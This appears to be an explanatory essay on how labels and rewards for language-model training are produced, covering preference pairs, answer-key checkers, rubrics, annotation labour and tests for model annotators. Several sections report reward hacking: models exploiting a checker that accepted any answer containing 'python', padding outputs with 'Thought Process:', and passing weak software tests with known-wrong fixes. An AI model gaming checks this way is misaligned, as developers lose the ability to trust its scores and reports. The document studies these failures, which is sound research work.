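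Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the second, bad answer in each pair was necessary. An early version of Olmo scored 70.3 on average across ten benchmarks. Training it to imitate only the chosen answers lowered its score to 64.5, while training it on the pairs raised its score from 70.3 to 72.9. The drop was surprising because the chosen answers came from a model that scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The team suspects that these answers were worse than the ones Olmo had already learned from.

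### Why can a pair that nobody judged teach anything?

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from a pair of answers even if neither is better than what the model could write itself, as long as one is better than the other. The method is called delta learning, after the difference (delta) between the two answers.

They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO keeps the formula for the probability of a preference but replaces the reward model's score with this one:

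score of an answer = β × ln(probability of the answer now / its probability before this training)

Here β is a constant that limits how far training moves the model. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, which can happen by making the chosen answer more likely or the rejected one less likely. Unlike imitation, this method also trains the model to avoid certain answers.

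In a toy experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters initially put an average of 5.9 bold headings in its answers. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned from the preferences to use more headings, and it used far more than any answer in the data. This effect is useful if the preferred answers have better reasoning, but it can also greatly amplify a small unwanted difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

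The main experiment started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model the Allen Institute had already trained to imitate good answers. The institute's preference data for this model used answers from much larger models, judged by GPT-4o, and the judging alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from two small models, and always marked the answer from the larger of the two as chosen.

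| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Pairs judged by GPT-4o, from large models | – | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. The difference between the last two rows is too small to matter, but a tie is notable because the small models' data was much cheaper. In the second row, the model improved by learning from the answers of a model that scored more than 11 points lower.

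Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, so by its judgement the rule mislabelled almost one pair in five. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9, no better than the rule, which suggests that labels only had to be right on average for this purpose.

A proof for a much simpler kind of model helps to explain this. Suppose a student model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time learns to prefer the answers of a teacher that is right 67% of the time to those of one that is right 60% of the time. When the teachers agree, the pushes towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one cancel out. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and if their mistakes are unrelated, the better teacher is the one that is right about 58% of the time.

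It seems odd that labels with 58% accuracy could help a student with 80%. The reason is that the correct labels push the student towards the true rule, while the wrong ones mostly push it in directions that have nothing to do with its own mistakes. In the proof, each model is a list of weights, and its closeness to the true rule is a number a between −1 and 1 (the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights). The student can improve if

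(a of better teacher − a of worse teacher) × (1 − a of student²) > a of student × overlap

The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error. The accuracies in the example mean that a is about 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers and 0.8 for the student. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072, so the student can improve as long as the overlap is below 0.09. The overlap could be as high as about 0.77 here, but in a model with many weights, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero. Training also has to stop before the student picks up the teachers' errors along with the useful signal.

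Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are probably less independent than the proof assumes. The proof shows that weak teachers can improve a strong student, but the evidence that they do so in practice comes from the experiments.

The rule also failed when Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen's largest model, with 72 billion parameters, with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. Training on these pairs made the Tülu model worse. They attribute this to both answers being far better than Tülu's own, so that avoiding the rejected ones meant avoiding good behaviour. A wider gap in quality between the two answers gave better results until the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which widening it made little difference.

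### Does the chosen answer have to be right?

Answers in maths are easy to check, and *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference pairs chosen by correctness train a model better than pairs chosen by model size. It used both kinds to train Nemotron-8B, a smaller reasoning model from NVIDIA. In one set, both solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, and only the chosen one had the right answer. In the other, the solutions came from two much weaker models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, and the larger model's solution was chosen without checking the answers. Both sets improved Nemotron-8B's maths by a similar amount. Training only on the chosen solutions, by imitation, helped when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but did harm when they came from the 7-billion-parameter model.

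They then paired correct and incorrect solutions from a single model in all four combinations of preferred and rejected solutions. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on maths before this training. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the score to 73.0%, the best result, while training it to prefer one incorrect solution to another raised it to 71.9%, the worst. Even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones improved the score.

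Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. To test this, they had a language model rate each solution, for instance on whether each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in these ratings worked as well as or better than training on all 16,500.

I would expect quality of reasoning to be part of the explanation, but the reversed pairs suggest another possibility.

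If training also helps when the wrong solution is labelled as better, some of the gain may come from this kind of training regardless of the labels. In one of Geng's experiments, by contrast, reversing the pairs lowered a model's average from 63.9 to 63.2. All these differences are within a couple of points, so neither result is conclusive.

The size of the gap between the two models mattered more outside maths. As Lee and colleagues took the chosen solutions from better and better models, maths scores hardly changed, but science and programming scores rose steadily.

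### What the leading developers disclose

The companies with the most capable models publish much less than the Allen Institute. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback and Constitutional AI among its training methods, and mentions paid workers who choose between answers. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document about the model's values and behaviour. According to the announcement, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations where it is relevant, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. These rankings are preference labels that a model makes from a text written by people.

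*Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by OpenAI researchers, describes a way to teach safety rules without human-written answers. One model is given the rules and writes answers, and a second model, also given the rules, grades them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) says that the training data includes material that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate".

None of these documents gives the number of preference labels, the share that came from people, or how often people checked labels made by models. Olmo 3 shows that a good model needs very few human preference labels of its own, but not how many Anthropic or OpenAI use. It also learned from other companies' models, whose developers may have paid for a great many such labels.

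### What a preference label claims

Preference pairs from any source are usually stored as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but the meaning of "chosen" depends on how the project made the pair.

In OpenAI's data, a preferred answer is one that a contractor ranked higher under the instructions of the time. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor following the instructions could therefore prefer a useful but slightly inaccurate answer when labelling the training data and reject the same answer in the final evaluation.

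In Anthropic's 2022 data on harmlessness, the "chosen" answer in each pair is the one that a model rated as fitting a randomly drawn principle better. Some of NVIDIA's pairs come closest to recording a fact, because the chosen answer to a maths problem matched the answer key and the rejected one did not. In Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs, the chosen answer is always the one that the larger model wrote, even if the smaller model's answer was better.

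## What do people decide when rules, tests or rubrics assign the label?

Whoever chose the size rule for Olmo 3's preference pairs determined 200,000 labels without comparing the answers in any pair. Other projects put far more work into the rule, which may be a set of short programs, an answer key, a suite of tests or a list of weighted criteria. People still exercise judgement when they make these rules, before any particular item comes up, so one bad decision can affect thousands of labels.

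### Functions that vote

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system of this kind, built at Stanford for weak supervision, which means training on labels from cheap and imperfect sources. Someone who knows the subject writes labelling functions, short programs that either assign a label to an item or abstain. A statistical model estimates how accurate each function is and combines their labels into a probability.

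One of their tasks was to find passages in medical papers which report that a chemical causes a disease. Three of the functions they describe work roughly like this:

1. If the word "causes" stands between the two names, vote true when the chemical comes first and false when the disease does.
2. If a toxicology database lists the chemical as a cause of the disease, vote true.
3. If the database lists the chemical as a treatment for the disease, vote false.

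Suppose these functions are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time when they vote, and that true and false are equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then works as it did for human annotators:

| Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Abstains | 90% |
| True | Abstains | False | 21% |
| Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | No label |

In the second row, a majority vote would have been a tie, but the odds are (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 0.26.

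Snorkel estimates how accurate the functions are from how often they agree, as the Dawid–Skene method does, so nobody has to supply the accuracies. A second model then trains on the probabilities and can pick up clues that no function uses. All 33 of the team's functions abstained on a sentence about myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, appearing after a dose of magnesium, but the trained network correctly identified the link. Ratner and colleagues report that in a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than with seven hours of labelling by hand, and the models performed 45.5% better on average.

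The functions contain assumptions that are easy to overlook. The second one labels a sentence by what is known about the world rather than by what the sentence says, but a paper may mention a known side effect only to say that the patient did not have it. Functions can also share a mistake. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme case in which five of ten functions always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent would estimate that the identical five are always right and the other five are right half the time. Snorkel therefore searches for functions that vote alike, and its users often wrote such functions. Users still labelled a small development set and the test set by hand.

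### Rewards from an answer key

The most important rules for training language models are now the ones that check answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name for this method, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", to *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, made the method popular, and Olmo 3 used it in its last stage of training.

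DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, on 32 questions at a time and had it write 16 answers to each. For a maths problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the code against tests. The model also earned a reward of equal weight for placing its reasoning between the required markers, but nobody checked the reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

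A reward of 1 or 0 becomes a training signal by comparison with the other answers to the same question. The algorithm, called GRPO, computes

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 answers pass, each of them gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure gets −0.6. If only one passes, it gets 3.9. If all pass or all fail, the question teaches the model nothing. The arithmetic also means that a single wrong verdict matters most on hard questions. When all 16 answers are wrong and the checker accepts one by mistake, that answer gets the full 3.9.

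A person or a model still has to write the answer key or the tests. The people who set a competition usually supply the answers to its problems. Subject experts wrote the answers to some of Olmo 3's exam questions, while GPT-4.1 wrote the tests that filtered some of its programming answers. Answer keys written by people contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgements on individual steps in maths solutions.

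DeepSeek chose not to use reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, they encouraged reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. It did need them for ordinary requests, which have no answer key. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its V3 model had judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

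### Right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted

Rule-based answer checkers for maths mostly fail by being too strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem whose reference answer is 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the checker rejected it because it wasn't written as a fraction. On 500 maths problems, this checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, so about half of its verdicts were wrong. In one case it approved a response that had miscopied the sum and left the answer box empty.

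Hand-written rules have particular trouble with words. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that they handle units badly, as in "3 hours", and *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary language in the answer or the key as the main cause of wrongful rejections. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers recognised 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

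Measuring such errors normally requires a person to judge which answers were right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) avoids this by rewriting a reference answer in a way that cannot change its mathematical meaning. If the checker rejects the new version, the checker is wrong. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of such rewrites. An engineer who picks a configuration therefore also decides which correct answers will be marked correct, probably without thinking of it as labelling.

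Tests for code more often err in the other direction and accept wrong programs, because they cover only the cases that someone thought of. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by as much as 19% to 29%. Added tests can also reject correct programs. For MBPP, another set of programming problems, inspection showed that about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed a longer set were correct. Tests that language models wrote for software repairs were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the reference repair.

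SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that measures how well models fix problems in real software. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the tasks sampled, a program that searched for loopholes found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Weak tests in a benchmark distort comparisons between models. R2E-Gym, a collection of similar tasks that developers can use for training, had the same weakness on at least 25% of tasks, and a model trained on those tasks could learn to write such repairs.

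*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from the fact that some checks can prove an answer wrong but cannot prove it right. A timetable that puts two classes in one room at the same time is wrong, but one that passes every check may still break a requirement that nobody wrote down. Formal proof has the same gap. The proof checker Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the person or model that wrote the statement translated the original problem faithfully.

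### Which errors spoil the training?

A checker that errs at random mostly slows learning down. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. On average, a right answer then earns 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference, which would be 1 with a perfect checker, is

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected = 0.7

When J is above zero, right answers still get higher rewards on average, and theory predicts slower progress towards the same goal. When J is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and when it is below zero, wrong answers get higher rewards on average.

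Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves J at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, so the formula leaves out something about the model.

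Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. In a controlled experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write "python", and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Real checkers have similar flaws. One language model used as a checker tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and by the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

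Testing the checker beforehand may not reveal the problem, since the model's answers change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate, although their survey compares studies with very different set-ups. Real users' mistakes likewise harmed spam filters more than random mistakes did.

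### Scores that rise on random rewards

A model's improvement after training on a set of labels doesn't show that the labels were good. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with GRPO and replacing the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
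|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

For the third row, the team took questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. The coin toss, however, had no connection with the answers.

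The effect depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse with the useless rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others. The other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might have strengthened. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, even with useless rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. This rise can't explain the whole improvement, because it would have added only about 8 points to overall accuracy if answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate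 as before. Either the answers with code also improved, or something else helped.

Shao and colleagues also proposed a mechanism by which random rewards could strengthen such a habit. GRPO limits how much a word's probability can rise in one update, in proportion to its current probability. With a cap of 20%, a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but a probability of 0.05 can only rise to 0.06. Random rewards raise some probabilities and lower others, and the cap may tilt the result towards what the model already tends to write.

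Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Their analysis indicates that the cap makes the model's output less varied but provides no useful learning signal by itself. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which contradicts the idea that only Qwen's maths models respond this way.

Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word. Wu and colleagues then trained and tested Qwen on computer-generated arithmetic that could not have been in its earlier training data. Correct rewards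 improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards made it worse.

This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised part of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memory explains everything, because long chains of arithmetic are a narrow skill and a habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes a broader explanation, that random rewards can make behaviour more usable if the starting model can already produce it from the information in the prompt.

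Another possibility is that much of the apparent gain comes from the model learning to use the expected answer format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, with official figures and standardised tests. Most of the papers had under-reported the starting model's score, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Shao's team itself found, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt improved the same Qwen model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without any training.

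The dispute is unresolved, but the practical lesson is the same either way. A conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test their methods on several model families and run a control with useless rewards. If the model improves nearly as much in the control as in the real run, researchers can learn little about the labels from the improvement.

More accurate labels can also do little to raise a model's scores. While preparing preference data, the *Tulu 3* team had GPT-4o rate answers to requests with explicit constraints, such as a word limit. Programs then checked more than 66,000 of the preferred answers, and only about 26,000 met their constraints. Training on only the pairs that passed raised the score for following instructions by one point and slightly lowered the average across all tests. The filtered set was less than half the size of the original, which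 may have reduced its advantage. The team kept the unfiltered pairs in its final mix for the smaller model.

### Rubrics for answers without a key

Most questions that people put to a chatbot have no single answer for a program to look up. A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria that a model judge can check one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight and compute

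reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

Suppose a patient asks about a new headache, and the rubric rewards an answer for naming the symptoms that need urgent care (weight 5), asking about current medicines (weight 3) and using plain language (weight 2). One answer names the symptoms and uses plain language, so it scores 7 out of 10. Another names the symptoms and asks about medicines, so it scores 8, and training favours it. If the person who wrote the rubric swaps the last two weights, the first answer scores 8 and the second 7, so training favours the first instead, even though the answers are the same and the judge has made no mistake.

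A small difference in score can have the same effect as a large one. In a group of two answers, GRPO's formula gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether they scored 8 and 7 or 10 and 0.

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, based on reference answers. The models also sorted the criteria into four categories, which the researchers weighted at 1.0 for "essential", 0.9 for "pitfall", 0.7 for "important" and 0.3 for "optional". Meeting two important criteria therefore adds more to the score than meeting one essential criterion. A rubric's author may not intend this, and it is hard to see from the category names.

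In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 health questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, for which physicians had written the rubrics.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
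| Judge uses physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by models did about as well as those written by physicians when the models had a reference answer to work from. Rubrics written without one were hardly better than showing the judge a reference answer. Much of a rubric's value seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, which the rubric makes easier for the judge to apply.

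In all the rubric runs in this table, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall mark instead of using the formula. This also worked best in the team's main experiments, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights potentially "brittle". With this method, people or models write the criteria, but the judge decides how much each one counts, and nobody can look up the weights afterwards. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

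The same model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers during training and in the main tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to how that model grades. A useful check is GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, where training with rubrics gave a relative improvement of up to 7% over training with a judge's plain marks, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Later work combines the two kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining answer keys for problems with a definite solution with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. Other researchers use rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty steps that happen to lead to a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi note that rubrics can still fail, either because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criterion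 itself is wrong. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a person's can reveal a misapplied criterion, but it may miss a wrong one if both are using it.

### Who gets paid to write the criteria?

AI companies buy much of this work from intermediaries such as Mercor, a start-up that began as a recruitment platform for engineers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports Mercor's claim that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which works out at about $133 per person. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available.

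凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese feature that is apparently a translation, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers in the industry. One of them, Katya, worked in content marketing until AI automated much of it. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Lawyers, bankers and teachers do similar work, and some spend days role-playing a company's staff to produce realistic documents for a model to use.

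Even if models can write rubrics as well as physicians, clients still pay people to write them, partly because they sometimes want criteria only for tasks that current models fail. A model that can't do a task is unlikely to supply a reliable reference answer for it, and Gunjal's rubrics were notably worse without one.

People also still label single items. A former online tutor told the reporter that he plays recorded conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each person starts and stops talking. Katya's second project was to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users.

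Writing criteria is skilled but insecure work. Katya's first project ended without warning within days. A later one was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she had to find questions the model would get wrong as well, with no extra time. Nearly all the workers interviewed said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell. Chris, a television writer, sometimes switched off the monitoring software and worked unpaid to stay within the time limit. If others do the same, the company's records will understate how long the tasks take.

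This pressure can also affect the labels. Data companies sell verified human expertise and forbid their workers to use AI. One retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. According to 凤凰网, she turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so they could not answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

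## How can one tell whether a model may replace human annotators?

Data companies forbid their workers to use AI, but many researchers now openly use language models in place of annotators. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) did a lot to make the practice respectable. The title is accurate, but it leaves open how anyone could tell that a model is better than the people whose labels define the right answer.

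### ChatGPT against the crowd

Gilardi and colleagues used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media platforms moderate content. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, sorting it into one of six topics, and identifying its stance on Section 230, a US law about the internet. Trained political science students supplied the reference labels, two for each text. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Mechanical Turk workers with good records then did the same tasks from the same written instructions.

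On average, ChatGPT matched the reference labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd label. Its accuracy was still modest on some tasks. When the only choice was whether a text was relevant, it labeled 59% to 83% of texts correctly, depending on the set of texts.

Those figures cover only texts on which both students agreed. Leaving out the disputed texts probably raised the accuracy of both ChatGPT and the crowd, though it may not have changed the gap between them much. The paper also reports that two ChatGPT runs gave the same label 91% or 97% of the time, depending on the randomness setting, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. Two runs of one model are more like one person answering twice than two people answering independently, so this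 comparison is little evidence of label quality.

Hate speech in Bangla was much harder for models. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 models sort 5,000 social media comments into six categories. GPT-4o mini reached an F1 of only 42% on comments about politicians, and small changes to the instructions often changed the models' labels. Larger models were not reliably better. All the models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1 and Gemini 2.0, are now old, and people also find it hard to agree on this task. These results are a reason to test a model again in each language, but they don't separate the difficulty of Bangla from that of hate speech.

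### Who can say that the model is better?

Gilardi's experiment could show that ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers, but not that it was more accurate than the students, because a label counted as correct only if it matched theirs. Whenever human labels define the truth, a model loses a point each time it is right and the people are wrong. A project needs some other standard to find out whether a model is better than its human reference.

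Experts usually provide the labels used to judge models and annotators. This works well when the experts are clearly more reliable than the annotators. When ImageNet was carefully relabelled, for example, the best classifiers agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. But this kind of comparison cannot show that a model is better than the experts.

Some labels can be checked against a later outcome. If a doctor and a model disagree about whether a mole in a photograph is cancerous, a biopsy can show which of them was right without relying on either's judgement. But doctors mostly biopsy moles that already look suspicious, so results are often missing for the others. Many labels also have no later outcome to check them against. A biopsy can't settle how irregular the edge of a mole looks, and nothing that happens later will show whether a tweet was offensive.

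When there are no better experts or known outcomes to check labels against, researchers can still test whether the model agrees with a panel of human annotators as well as another person would. This is a lower standard than correctness, but it may be enough for a project that would otherwise hire one more annotator.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical procedure. It requires at least three people to label randomly chosen items, usually 50 to 100. They should do so without seeing the model's answers, which would pull their labels towards the model's.

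1. Leave out one annotator, say Ann.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators Ann agrees with, and what share the model agrees with.
3. Count the items on which the model does at least as well as Ann, and those on which Ann does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's total is higher than Ann's minus a margin. The margin is 10 percentage points if Ann is a crowd worker, 15 if she is a skilled annotator and 20 if she is an expert.
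5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ann and the model label 100 items. They do equally well on 70, Ann does better on 18, and the model does better on 12. Counting ties for both, Ann scores 88% and the model 82%. The gap of 6 points has a standard error of about 5.5 points. It is 2.6 standard errors below the margin for experts, which is enough for the model to win. It is only 0.7 standard errors below the margin for crowd workers, so the model would not win under that margin.

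So the same labels would let the model replace Ann if she were an expert but not if she were a crowd worker. Calderon and colleagues allow a larger loss for experts because their time costs more. That makes sense for a project on a tight budget, but a project that hired experts because mistakes have serious consequences might want to allow a smaller loss for experts than for crowd workers.

The procedure partly avoids the circularity, because a model can do better than each individual on the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed list of answers, a model that always gave the majority's label would get the highest possible score, even on items where the majority was wrong.

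They tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them, in some cases only after seeing a few labelled examples. Plain accuracy was a poor predictor of which models passed. In one dataset, crowd workers chose which of 16 relations connected two words. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but passed, because two workers agreed only 33% of the time. In another dataset, experts compared two conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but failed, even with the wider margin for experts. Most of those conversations had only about two expert labels, though, so the model was often compared with a single other person, and noise may explain part of the failure.

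A model can also pass one part of a task and fail another. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Some of the datasets had been public for years, so the models' training data may have included the human labels.

### Swapping one label in three

Calderon's test requires the same people to label all the items, but on a crowd platform, one person may label five items and leave. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 datasets they wanted to use did not meet this requirement. They designed a test that can be used without knowing who gave which label.

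It starts with at least three human labels per item. A program draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It then replaces one of the three labels on every item with the model's and measures agreement again. It does this 300 times with new draws. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, agreement falls by less than

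margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

If people agree at 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so agreement in the mixed panel may fall to just above 0.56. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The data must rule out that the model makes the panel worse by more than the margin, but the model doesn't have to improve the panel.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated annotators, for whom they knew the true labels. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate models. They found similar results on a set of small photographs that came with separate reference labels. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate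 combinations.

An earlier procedure, from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025), is stricter in one respect, because the model must not noticeably change the panel's agreement in either direction. A model that made the labels more consistent would fail. This suits a project that wants to preserve the spread of human opinion, but it would reject a model for being more reliable than people. The paper's model passed on film ratings and failed on judging political claims. This failure means the study did not show that the model was equivalent to a person, which is a weaker finding than showing that it was different.

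### Which tasks can models take over?

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. Some models couldn't handle some kinds of data, which left 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. The models passed in 71 of these pairs (35%). When each model used whichever prompt worked best, the number rose to 95 (47%). Picking the best of several attempts on the same items gives a model extra chances to pass by luck, so the 35% figure is safer.

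The task mattered more than the model. The table shows four datasets on which all the models had the same result.

| Task | Agreement among people | Agreement with one label from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | All |
| Captions for photographs | 0.87 | 0.82 | None |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | None |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | None |

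Models can fail even when people agree on the right answer. People agreed almost perfectly about loneliness, but the models still gave different answers. Differences of opinion may partly explain the models' poor results on persuasion. No model passed on a well-known dataset of hate speech either.

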